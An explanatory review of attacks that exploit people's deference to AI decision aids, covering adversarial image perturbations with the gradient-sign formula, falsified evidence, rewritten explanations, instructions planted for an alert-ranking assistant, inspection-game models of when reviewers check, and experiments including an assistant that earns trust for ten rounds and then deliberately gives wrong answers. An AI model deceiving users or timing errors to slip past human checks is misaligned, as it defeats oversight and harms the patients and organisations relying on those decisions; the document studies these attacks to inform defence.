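# Attacks that exploit human deference to AI decision aids

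## How an attacker can exploit a reviewer who trusts an AI aid

An AI decision aid analyses a case and gives a person a recommendation, score or warning, and the person makes the decision. Hospitals use such aids to read scans, and security teams use them to rank alerts. Organisations often count the person as a safeguard, assuming that someone who sees the AI's mistakes can correct them. An attacker can get past that safeguard by causing an AI error that the person will not see or will not look for.

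Human-factors researchers study how pilots, clinicians and other operators rely on automation, mostly automation that fails by accident. Researchers in adversarial machine learning study adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and mostly leave out the human user. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, screened a curated list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

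### One scan, from the machine to the report

A patient with atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, has a chest X-ray. The X-ray machine sends the image to the hospital's archive, and a copy goes to a classifier, an AI model that outputs a probability for each disease on its list. Software may use those probabilities to move suspected disease up the radiologist's queue. The radiologist opens the image with the AI's output beside it, reaches a conclusion and writes a report. The treating doctor, and perhaps an insurer, will act on that report.

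Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, name several points at which an attacker could interfere: the imaging data before the AI analyses it, the image-processing systems, and the data in transit between systems. Software that relays the AI's answer to the radiologist could also alter it. The attacker may also be an insider with legitimate access. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, pointed out that healthcare providers and insurers have a financial stake in diagnoses, and that anyone who submits images to a model can influence its output without access to the model or the computers that run it.

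If an attacker makes the classifier miss atelectasis on a scan, the radiologist can still see it on the image. But the scan may sit lower in the queue, and Pal and colleagues warn that a wrong output can draw clinical attention away from a finding even when a radiologist remains responsible for the diagnosis. Whether the report is correct depends on how the radiologist uses the AI's answer.

The radiologist here is the **reviewer**, the person who sees an AI system's output and makes or approves the decision. **Deference** means accepting that output without independently checking the evidence, in this case the X-ray. Deference may or may not be a mistake. **Automation bias** is the tendency to follow automated advice even when contrary information is available. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the concept to aviation research and cites later evidence from clinical decision support,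 where experience weakens the bias but does not remove it.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. Human-factors researchers call these errors of omission and errors of commission (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). A radiologist who misses atelectasis because the AI raised no alert makes an error of omission. One who reports a nonexistent disease because the AI flagged it makes an error of commission. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of aviation, medical and military studies attributed automation bias to how people allocate attention (summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026). People skip verification most when their mental workload is high.

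### Why following the aid can be sensible

Suppose an aid gives the wrong answer in 2 cases out of 100, and an independent check takes five minutes. Checking all 100 cases takes more than eight hours and can correct at most two errors. A reviewer who would make five mistakes per 100 cases working alone would do worse by ignoring the aid. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures such decisions against the score of a rational decision-maker who, in each case, picks the action with the higher expected payoff given the available information. By that standard, a reviewer who follows a wrong answer is not at fault if the available information favoured following it.

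A reviewer should ideally follow good advice and reject bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. But telling them apart usually requires checking, and reviewers can check only some of the advice, which they choose in fairly regular ways. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that several writers on medical AI worry that clinicians may also feel compelled to follow a system because of the breadth of data behind it.

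According to Fan and colleagues, people inspect outputs more closely when mistakes are costly and there is time to look, and they rely on the AI under a tight deadline. If a model is accurate on the first few tasks, its users relax, and a serious error can then pass unnoticed. An attacker can therefore wait for a busy shift or a long run of good answers. But a few conspicuous errors make people hesitate to use the system again, so frequent attacks destroy the deference they depend on.

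### Errors that arise by themselves and errors that someone causes

A developer who reports that an aid is 98 per cent accurate has usually measured it on a sample meant to resemble ordinary use. The figure is a fair guide to errors that arise by themselves, but a poor guide to **engineered errors**, which are caused on purpose, because the attacker picks the cases.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes the model will get an ordinary input wrong. An aid that is 98 per cent accurate on 10,000 cases fails on 200 of them, and an attacker who is free to keep trying needs only one such failure. The paper also cites earlier work on an artificial dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose measured error rate was below one in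 100 million.

The paper's main text treats a higher ordinary error rate as a security weakness in itself. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, argued separately that the number of errors rarely matters for security, and that what counts is whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Some errors affect so few of the possible inputs that a random sample would never contain them, yet anyone with the right method can produce them at will. On either view, a reviewer's experience is a weak defence. A reviewer learns from years of work with an aid how often it fails by accident, but that rate does not apply to a case that someone has tampered with.

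An attacker can also choose cases in which a wrong answer looks reasonable. Finlayson and colleagues note that specialists disagree even on well-defined imaging tasks. If an attacker alters only images whose true diagnosis is hard to establish, expert reviewers will struggle to show that anyone interfered. Hospitals also have the most to gain from an AI opinion on these borderline images.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes counting a failure as a successful attack only if the attacker has a feasible path, the attacker's capabilities are stated, an observer can record the behaviour, and the failure damages something the system exists to achieve. In the paper's example, an attacker plants instructions in material later retrieved by an assistant that ranks security alerts. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident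 and never passes it to a human analyst. Nobody has broken into a server or stolen a password, and the analyst has not misjudged the incident because it never reached them.

### Three kinds of manipulation

An attacker can interfere with the AI's input, the evidence itself, or the output the reviewer receives from the AI. How much a careful human check helps depends on which of these the attacker targets.

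An **invisible perturbation** is a change to an input that alters the AI's output but not what a person sees or would conclude from it. Pal and colleagues used an image generator to rebuild chest X-rays with slight differences that misled disease classifiers. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9 per cent of the altered images in a test on atelectasis alone, and for 73.8 per cent in a test on many diseases, so about a quarter of the changes in the second test were not invisible. Only one clinician seems to have judged the images, and the researchers call the assessment an initial one.

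Claims that a change is invisible need this kind of test. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) bases its claim that altered X-rays look identical to the originals on visual inspection by the researchers. Pal and colleagues, also working with chest X-rays, found that the simplest attack left conspicuous noise across the image. Gilmer and colleagues add that whether people notice a change depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search. Hidden instructions can serve the same purpose as altered pixels. They are text in a document that a language model reads and may obey but a human reader does not notice.

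**Falsified evidence** is an input whose content has been changed, so that a person who examines it may also be wrong. A dishonest clinic could submit a genuine X-ray of a different patient who does have the disease. The AI and the radiologist might both read the image correctly and still be wrong about the patient. Looking harder at the X-ray would not help, but comparing it with the patient's earlier images might. Finlayson and colleagues explain that many medical images are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. An invisible perturbation would pass that comparison, so an attacker in medicine has a reason to prefer it.

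In other settings, an attacker may prefer to fool both the human and the AI. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an intruder facing a guard beside a face-recognition camera would rather have a good prosthetic disguise that fools both than a pair of glasses that fools only the camera. In 2018 they could find no convincing real case in which an attacker needed a change that nobody could distinguish from the original, though a subtle change might give an attacker deniability or more time before discovery. Their argument implies that human review should not be judged by invisible perturbations alone.

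A **manipulated message** is a change to what the AI tells the reviewer, such as its answer, explanation or confidence score, but not to the evidence. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes an attacker who changes only the wording of the explanation, for instance by rewriting it in the software between the model and the screen, and leaves the question, the model and the displayed answer alone. More than 200 participants reported nearly the same trust in misleading explanations of wrong answers as in honest explanations. A reviewer could still find the error by checking the evidence, but a persuasive explanation makes checking seem unnecessary.

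### How a small change flips a classifier

The simplest image classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and labels the image "diseased" if the total passes a threshold. To increase the total, an attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one, each by the same tiny amount. With 150,000 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per pixel, each pixel moves the total by 0.00007, and together they move it by 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.03. A classifier can therefore handle ordinary image noise well and still fail when an attacker chooses changes of the same size.

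Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, extended this reasoning to neural networks with a one-step formula:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

- x is the input, here the list of pixel values, and y is its correct label.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set.
- J is the cost function used in training, which is large when the model's answer is far from y.
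- ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the cost with respect to the input. It gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which the cost changes as that pixel gets brighter.
- sign keeps only the direction: +1, −1 or 0.
- ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any pixel.
- η (eta) is the resulting perturbation, and the altered image is x + η.

Training adjusts θ to lower the cost. The formula leaves θ alone and adjusts the image to raise it.

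Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a simple model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The model made errors on 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits and 99 per cent of altered ones. The alterations were visible (ε was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1), but people could still read the digits easily. On a photograph, a change of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file records, changed the label that a large image classifier gave. A neural network that misclassified 89.4 per cent of altered digits did so with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent, so a reviewer who checked only low-confidence answers would have skipped most of these errors.

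The formula works, but the reason is less settled. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed its success to networks behaving almost like the simple weighted sum above. If so, an image and its altered version should fall within one region where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test where they fell in different regions, with more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

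The formula also requires the model's parameters, which an outsider may lack. Inputs altered to fool one model often fool others, and Finlayson and colleagues observed in 2018 that most successful medical image classifiers started from the same few pretrained networks, which should make such transfer easier. Pal and colleagues left transfer between independently trained models, and between hospitals, for future work, so their results show what an attacker with good knowledge of the classifier could do.

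### Would the reviewer check, and would a check find the error?

An attacker who fools an AI aid must also get its wrong output past the human reviewer, as Fan and colleagues stress in their 2025 paper. The output reaches the final decision if the reviewer does not check the evidence, or checks it and finds nothing wrong. Two questions therefore apply to any experiment, accident record or legal rule in this area: would the reviewer check, and would a check find the error?

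Most studies bear on either whether a reviewer will check the AI's output or what a check would find. The clinician in the study by Pal and colleagues was there to look at the images, so the 95.9 per cent figure is evidence of what a check would find, not that a radiologist with a long queue and a "no finding" on the screen would check. The trust ratings in *When AI Persuades* concern willingness to check, but only indirectly, since a person can trust an explanation and still verify it. If the evidence is falsified, a reviewer can check every case carefully and still approve the wrong one, unless the check reaches a source that the attacker did not control.

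## Mathematical models of the attacker and the reviewer

Modelers can estimate how much a human check helps by assigning a probability to each step of an attack, first fooling the AI and then getting past the reviewer.

### The chance that an attack gets through

The **flip rate**, s, is the share of attacks that make the AI give the output the attacker wants. The **check rate**, q, is the share of cases in which the reviewer examines the evidence independently. The **catch rate**, c, is the share of engineered errors that such a check finds. To stop an error, the reviewer has to look at the evidence and also find the error there, which happens with probability qc. The error therefore survives review with probability 1 − qc. Since the attack must also have fooled the AI, the chance that it gets through is

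s(1 − qc)

The table gives this chance for an attack that fools the AI nine times out of ten (s = 0.9). The values are illustrative.

| Check rate q | Catch rate c | Chance that the attack gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.68 |

A catch rate of 0.95 suits an invisible perturbation, because a reviewer who looks at the image sees what was there before the attack. The danger is that the reviewer doesn't look, so raising the check rate from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the attacker's chance of success from 0.73 to 0.22. A catch rate of 0.3 suits falsified evidence. With a check rate of 0.8, this attack still succeeds about two times in three, and checking every case would lower its chance only to 0.63. A hospital worried about falsified evidence gains more by raising the catch rate c, for example by showing the radiologist the patient's earlier images.

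The formula uses average rates, but an attacker may be able to target cases that the reviewer is less likely to check. Suppose a reviewer checks half of all cases with a catch rate of 0.95. If the reviewer picks those cases at random, an attack gets through with probability 0.47. If the reviewer checks only the low-confidence answers, an attacker who can produce confident wrong answers is never checked and gets through with probability 0.9.

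The rates can also depend on one another. A stronger alteration fools the AI more often, but it may leave visible noise that prompts the reviewer to look. Suppose a faint alteration has s = 0.6 and q = 0.2, a strong one has s = 0.95 and q = 0.6, and c is 0.95 for both. The faint one gets through more often (0.49 against 0.41), although it fools the AI less often.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same product to company audits. An auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls, and finds a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time, catches a given faulty control with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Over three yearly audits the probability rises to 0.686, because the fault stays in place and the auditor has three chances to find it. Repetition instead helps an attacker who submits three separate altered cases. If every case fools the AI and the reviewer catches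 each with probability 0.32, at least one gets through with probability 0.97.

### When attacker and reviewer respond to each other

So far q has been fixed. In practice, a reviewer who never sees an attack may stop checking, and an attacker who expects a check may not attack. Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which one party spends resources to check whether another keeps to the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the standard survey, traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

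Assume for simplicity that every attack fools the AI (s = 1). A check costs the reviewer k, and a missed attack costs L. If a share p of cases carries an attack, a check saves pcL on average, so it pays only if

p > k/(cL)

With k = 5, L = 1,000 and c = 0.8, the threshold is about 0.6 per cent, or one case in 160. If attacks are rarer than that, a reviewer who weighs costs has no reason to check. At c = 0.1 the threshold rises to 5 per cent, so the reviewer also has less reason to perform a poor check.

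The attacker gains G if the reviewer misses the attack and loses F if the reviewer catches it. The expected result is (1 − qc)G − qcF, and attacking stops paying once

qc ≥ G/(G + F)

With G = 10 and F = 40, the right-hand side is 0.2. A reviewer with a catch rate of 0.8 can deter the attacker by checking a quarter of cases. At a catch rate of 0.1, the required check rate would be 2, which is impossible, and the attacker would gain 5 per attempt on average even if the reviewer checked every case. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for a state that has signed an arms-control treaty. The state complies if its chance of escaping detection is small enough, given the gain from cheating and the sanction for it.

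Neither side can settle on a fixed choice in this game. If the reviewer never checks, the attacker gains by attacking. If attacks are common, the reviewer gains by checking, but enough checking makes attacks unprofitable, and once attacks stop, the checks seem wasteful. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, both sides choose at random. With c = 0.8, the attacker attacks 0.6 per cent of cases and the reviewer checks 25 per cent.

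Each side's equilibrium rate depends on the other side's costs, so a heavier penalty for the attacker lowers the rate of checking but not the rate of attack. If F rises from 40 to 90, the reviewer needs to check only 12.5 per cent of cases in equilibrium, and the attack rate stays at 0.6 per cent. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, also find that heavier penalties lower the equilibrium audit rate, in a model where one AI answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. They show that the equilibrium is in general not stable, so two parties that adjust gradually may not settle there.

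An organisation can do better by committing to a check rate in advance. At the equilibrium above, the average cost is 6.25 per case, counting both checks and missed attacks. If the organisation committed to checking just over 25 per cent of cases at random, and the attacker believed it, attacks would no longer be worthwhile and the cost would fall to about 1.25 per case, all of it from checks. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) calls this "inspector leadership". The commitment is hard to keep, because once attacks stop, every check finds nothing and a busy reviewer is tempted to skip the next one. Trials are needed to find out whether real reviewers stick to a random schedule.

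The reviewer's checks must also be unpredictable to the attacker. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector has a limited number of inspections, and the other party, who can count them, follows the rules only while some remain. A reviewer with a known daily quota of checks would likewise be open to attack once the quota ran out.

Avenhaus gives an example from Munich's public transport, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In his model, inspectors should check passengers with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, and fines then cover the cost of inspection. Munich's figures roughly matched the recommended check rate. He suggests the shortfall arose partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could start work.

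### What the inspection game leaves out

The game counts only the errors that an attacker causes. A real check also finds the AI's own errors, which can justify checking even without an attacker. Suppose the AI errs by itself in 2 per cent of cases, each error costs 1,000, and a check finds 80 per cent of them. A check then saves 16 on average and costs 5, so the reviewer should check everything. If a better model brings the natural error rate below 0.6 per cent, these errors alone no longer justify checking, and an attacker may find it easier to get past the reviewer of an excellent AI than a mediocre one.

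Checks can also do harm when a reviewer overrules an AI that was right. Suppose this happens in 2 per cent of checks on unattacked cases and costs 200 each time. The attack rate above which checking is worthwhile then rises from 0.6 to about 1.1 per cent. Avenhaus includes false alarms in his treaty model and finds that full compliance can no longer be an equilibrium. If every state complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, the inspector would stop, and a state could then gain by cheating.

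The game also assumes that the reviewer calculates whether checking is worthwhile. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives this some support. It proposes that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against its benefit, and so rely too much on the AI when checking is laborious. But reviewers have little evidence from which to estimate p, because attacks that get through usually leave no trace. At the equilibrium above, one case in 160 carries an attack, but the reviewer catches only one attack per 800 cases. A reviewer who mistook the rate of caught attacks for the true rate would conclude that checking was not worth the effort.

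The person who does the check may also not be the person harmed by a missed attack. If a missed attack costs the hospital 1,000 but the radiologist only 100, the attack rate at which the radiologist has reason to check rises to 6 per cent. Colleagues can affect whether people check too. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), people choose at each step to use the AI with or without verification. Unverified use becomes more attractive as more of their neighbours adopt it, so verification can fade from a whole group. In a hospital where that happened, q would fall even if costs and attack rates stayed the same.

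### A reviewer whose trust changes with experience

Fan and colleagues (2025) model a reviewer who learns from each case whether to trust the AI. To show how little earlier work had done this, they searched a list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025, maintained by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, and found nine relevant ones. They first searched titles and abstracts for 15 words such as "trust", "behavior" and "confidence", which left 5,719 papers. They then used a language model to score how closely each abstract matched descriptions of six human-related themes, and verified the matches by hand. Of the nine, four dealt with trust, three with ethical and social implications, and two with how people perceive altered inputs. None fell under effects on decision-making.

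Nine relevant papers is probably an undercount. The list covers preprints from a single server, and the search depends on the chosen words and a similarity cut-off. The paper cites a 2021 reader study of altered medical images by Zhou and colleagues, but its table shows no relevant paper for 2021. Even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be about 1 per cent.

In the model, a reviewer works through a sequence of tasks with the same AI, and two equations update the reviewer's reliance:

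rᵢ = γDᵢ + (1 − γ)Iᵢ

r*ᵢ₊₁ = αr*ᵢ + (1 − α)rᵢ₊₁

- rᵢ is the reliance that current conditions suggest, and r*ᵢ is the running score that carries over from task to task.
- Dᵢ reflects how well the AI seemed to do on the previous task.
- Iᵢ collects the reviewer's self-confidence and the task's risk, complexity and time pressure. Confidence and risk lower reliance, and time pressure raises it.
- γ sets the weight of the AI's performance against these other factors.
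- α sets the weight of the old running score, r*ᵢ, against the newly computed rᵢ₊₁.

The reviewer accepts the AI's answer if r* is at or above a threshold and decides alone otherwise, so q is either 0 or 1 on each task. Fan and colleagues assume that an attack cannot deceive the person, so c depends only on the ordinary mistakes of a reviewer who looks.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7, reliance starts at 0.8, α = 0.2, and situational factors are left out. An attack on the first task makes the AI look bad, with a performance score of 0.3, and reliance falls to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. This is below the threshold, so the reviewer handles the next task alone. If the AI scores 0.85 on that task, reliance rises to 0.76 and the reviewer goes back to accepting the AI's answers.

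Fan and colleagues use this mechanism to compare attacks early in a sequence of tasks, late in it, and split between the two ends. They give a formula for each schedule's average error over all tasks. The table below applies their formulas to ten tasks, using the error rates from their simulation (20 per cent for the AI, 10 per cent for the human). It counts every successful attack as one error and assumes that, in the split schedule, the reviewer distrusts the AI only on tasks two and three.

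| Attacked tasks | Average error over ten tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| First | 0.19 |
| Last | 0.28 |
| First and second | 0.19 |
| Ninth and tenth | 0.27 |
| First and tenth | 0.34 |

An attack on the first task leaves the team slightly better off than no attack, because it makes the reviewer rely less on an AI that is less accurate than they are. If two attacks come in a row, the second fails because the reviewer has already stopped trusting the AI. Spacing them apart gives the reviewer time to regain trust, so both succeed.

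The simulation had ten tasks and between zero and ten attacks. Two attacks achieved the highest score, and beyond two or three the results levelled off or fell. Other runs varied the threshold and the accuracy of the AI and the human. The team was much more vulnerable when the human reviewer was less accurate or trusted easily. No people took part, so the finding that more attacks are not always more effective follows from the reliance rule. Experiments with human-AI teams give it some support. *Learning to Lie* (2025) warns that too many reckless mistakes could cause an abrupt loss of trust, which would limit further harm.

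Parts of the argument do not fit together well. After the same single bad result, the reviewer never trusts the AI again in the early schedule but regains trust after a few good results in the split schedule. If trust also returned after task three in the early schedule, the average error there would be 0.26, and waiting until the last task would gain the attacker very little. The formulas also assume a low α, so that recent events dominate, while the simulation sets α at 0.8. With that value, the score of 0.3 in the example above lowers reliance only from 0.8 to 0.70, which still meets the threshold.

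The ranking of schedules also depends on the human being more accurate than the AI. Fan and colleagues call this a conservative assumption and acknowledge that it does not always hold. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time and the human 80 per cent, the formulas would give 0.28 for an attack on the first task and 0.19 for one on the last. An obvious early failure would then do more damage than a late one, because the reviewer would rely less on the more accurate AI.

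A reviewer's trust can fall only if the reviewer finds out that the AI was wrong. Fan and colleagues consider driving, where a driver who misses an altered stop sign may still notice the car accelerating. A radiologist may learn of a missed finding months later or never, and without that feedback an attacker has no reason to limit attacks to preserve trust.

### Whether an altered input can fool the reviewer too

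Fan and colleagues cite two experimental papers to support their assumption that attacks do not affect human judgement. Both papers found that altered images do influence people, though the effects were small or depended on very brief viewing.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, added a layer that imitates the blur of human peripheral vision to each of ten image classifiers, then altered photographs to mislead all ten at once. They showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each and asked, for example, whether the animal was a cat or a dog. People made more mistakes on the altered images than on the originals, and more than on control images with the same alteration turned upside down, so general loss of image quality does not explain the effect. The alterations were noticeable on the screen,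 but they generally did not mislead people who had unlimited time.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants saw two slightly different versions of one picture and chose, for example, which looked more like a cat. They favoured the version that classifiers also rated as more cat-like, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points over chance. This shows that people are sensitive to the alterations, but a forced choice between near-identical pictures is weak evidence of how often a reviewer would misread one. A supplementary experiment tested this more directly by giving people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. They made errors on 13.5 per cent of altered images and 8.9 per cent of controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge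 that the alteration may simply have hidden useful detail.

Errors of that size would leave the catch rate near 0.9, and older evidence is consistent with this. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), online participants read about 95 per cent of altered handwritten digits correctly, the same as for unaltered digits. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed with classifiers' labels for adversarial images at close to chance level once the experimenters controlled which images and answer options they showed.

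*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) provides the strongest evidence against the assumption that the person is never fooled. Alterations designed with networks trained to resist attack changed people's answers for about 90 per cent of the images at the largest size limit described. Alterations of limited size designed with an ordinary network hardly affected people. An attacker who uses the more resistant kind of network can therefore mislead the person as well. Such alterations are falsified evidence, even though they are small by a numerical measure. With a catch rate of 0.1, s = 0.9 and a reviewer who checks 80 per cent of cases, the attack gets through with probability 0.83, against 0.18 if the person were never fooled.

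Participants in these studies sorted everyday objects or digits without seeing an AI recommendation. Radiologists judge subtler differences while seeing the AI's answer, so their catch rate needs to be measured separately.

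## Experiments on how attacks change people's reliance over time

In the simulation by Fan and colleagues, visible errors made the reviewer lose trust in the AI. Two research groups have tested how real people respond when someone makes an AI aid fail on purpose. One studied an attacker who wants people to give up a good aid, and the other studied an attacker who wants people to keep accepting wrong answers.

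### Opposite goals, opposite cases

An attacker who wants people to stop using an aid needs them to notice its errors. When a fraud-detection aid keeps flagging a company's invoices, for instance, the company would gain if investigators stopped reading the alerts. In the notation of the previous section, an attack fools both the AI and the reviewer with probability s(1 − qc), and only the AI with probability sqc. These probabilities add up to s, so at a given flip rate, a case that suits an attacker trying to get past the reviewer is a poor choice for one trying to make people abandon the aid.

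Suppose an aid names the birds in photographs, s is 0.9, and the reviewer looks at every picture. On a clear photograph of a gull, the catch rate might be 0.95, so the reviewer notices the attack with probability 0.86 and it gets through with probability 0.05. On a blurred photograph of a sparrow, the catch rate might be 0.4, so the reviewer notices the attack with probability 0.36 and it gets through with probability 0.54. An attacker would therefore do better with the gull to make people abandon the aid, and with the sparrow to get a wrong answer accepted.

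The number of attacks also depends on the attacker's goal. Every conspicuous failure helps an attacker who wants people to abandon the aid, until someone investigates, but an attacker who needs the reviewer's trust has to limit how many errors they cause.

### Attacks meant to make people give up a good aid

For *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to identify birds. The aid was an image classifier that chose among nine kinds of bird and was right on 96 per cent of test images. In each task, participants named the bird, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. The analysis covers the 225 people who passed two attention checks.

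Each person did 26 tasks in two phases. In the first phase, the researchers attacked 5 of the 16 tasks by adding noise to the image, so the aid could be right on at most 11. They used the second phase to measure how much people still relied on the aid. They attacked none of the 10 tasks in this phase, and the aid was right on all of them.

The researchers divided participants at random into four groups, which differed in two ways:

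- Some people saw attacks on 5 randomly chosen images, and others on the 5 images where people were likely to be most confident of their own answer.
- For some people the AI gave a randomly chosen wrong answer, and for others the "least likely" one, meaning the kind of bird that the classifier's internal measurements rated least similar to the image.

To find out which images people were confident about, the researchers first had 179 other people identify birds without an AI. They treated an image as high-confidence if most people gave the same answer, and trained a second model to predict this for new images. They expected attacks on high-confidence images to do more damage because two of them had earlier found that people judge an AI by whether it agrees with them when they feel sure.

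The results leaned in the expected direction, but the effects were small. People who saw attacks on high-confidence images reported lower trust than people who saw attacks on random images. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if timing had no effect, was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. People in the first group also gave the AI's answer as their final answer less often in the second phase (p = 0.031). The AI was always right in that phase, so participants made a mistake whenever they rejected its answer. Timing accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the variation between people in trust and 2.1 per cent in reliance.

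A third measure, the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it, showed no significant difference. This measure reflects deference better than overall agreement does, since people can agree with an AI without being influenced by it. But it rests on fewer decisions per person, so a real effect is harder to detect. Lu and colleagues tested three outcomes. A common correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold to about 0.017, and none of their results meets it.

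The kind of wrong answer made no significant difference. Lu and colleagues suspect that birds their classifier treats as very different may not look very different to people. All four groups saw attacks, so the experiment cannot show how much five attacks reduce trust compared with none.

### Inferring trust from what people accept

Lu and colleagues then designed a program that decides before each task whether an attack's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The program cannot observe trust directly, so it uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unseen state changes from step to step and affects what an observer sees. Here the unseen state is the person's trust, which may change after each task depending on whether the person felt confident and whether there was an attack. Trust affects the chance that the person accepts the AI's answer, and the program revises its estimate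 of trust after every decision.

The attacker's score, U, is

U = wₐN_accept + wᵣN_reject − cN_attack

- N_accept and N_reject count the AI answers that the person accepts and rejects, and N_attack counts the attacks.
- wₐ and wᵣ are the attacker's gains from each acceptance and rejection, set at 0 and 0.5 in the tests.
- c is the cost of an attack, which the researchers varied from 0 to 0.3. (It is not the catch rate c.)

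The program attacks when doing so raises its expected score over the next two tasks. One test used two invented types of people, one trusting and one sceptical. The table gives the acceptance rates the researchers used and the attacker's gain from a single attack. The gain is shown before subtracting the attacker's later loss, which is half the drop in acceptance.

| Simulated person | Person's confidence in own answer | Accepts without attack | Accepts under attack | Attacker's gain |
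|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Trusting | Low | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Sceptical | High | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Sceptical | Low | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

If an attack carries a penalty of 0.2, it is worthwhile only when a trusting person is confident. The program therefore has to identify the type of person, which it can do from a few acceptances and rejections.

The program did as well as attacking every task when the penalty for each attack was low, and as well as never attacking when it was high. At moderate penalties it beat both, as well as random attacks and a simple rule of attacking whenever the person was probably confident. However, Lu and colleagues ran all these tests on simulated people. For one set of tests, they fitted the simulated behaviour to data from the bird experiment using the same kind of hidden Markov model that the attacker then learned,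 which favours the method.

The score also rewards the attacker when someone rejects a wrong answer, as a good reviewer should. In the test with two invented types, acceptance depends only on the type, the person's confidence and whether the current task is under attack, so an attack has no effect on later decisions. The attacker's whole gain there comes from people correctly rejecting bad advice, so the test is weak evidence that the program could drive people away from a good aid.

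Lu and colleagues suggest that defenders make the AI especially robust on images that people find easy, or plant decoys among those images to detect attackers. Either defense would help against an attacker who wants people to abandon the aid, but one who wants them to accept a wrong answer would target the difficult images.

### An assistant that is reliable for ten rounds and then lies

*Learning to Lie* reports an experiment in which an AI assistant first earned people's trust and then deliberately gave wrong answers. The 75 participants, all university students, worked in 25 teams of three to play 25 rounds of a trivia game with the assistant. The researchers told the teams to form an opinion of the assistant but did not warn them that it might mislead them.

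In each round the players chose a difficulty level and answered the question individually. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed it, and each divided 100 "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points placed on whoever was right. If a player put 50 points on the assistant, 30 on herself and 10 on each teammate, and only the assistant and one teammate were right, she added 60 to the score. Players learned the correct answer at the end of the round.

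In the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 per cent of the time. The players' own accuracy was probably much lower. The preprint lists accuracy by difficulty for 375 of the 625 rounds, and if these figures describe the players' own answers, the players were right about 42 per cent of the time in those ten rounds. Placing points on the assistant therefore made sense. In a chat log from round four, a player who had no idea of the answer chose Hertfordshire only because the AI did.

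From round 11, the assistant chose in each round whether to be right or wrong. When it chose to be wrong, it agreed with the player with the best record so far, if that player was also wrong. It always gave the right answer if all three players had it. The researchers adopted this rule to simplify the computation, but it also kept the assistant from contradicting a team that was unanimously right, which would have been its most conspicuous error. Players also placed fewer points on the assistant when questions were easy, so an attacker had more to gain from giving a wrong answer on hard ones.

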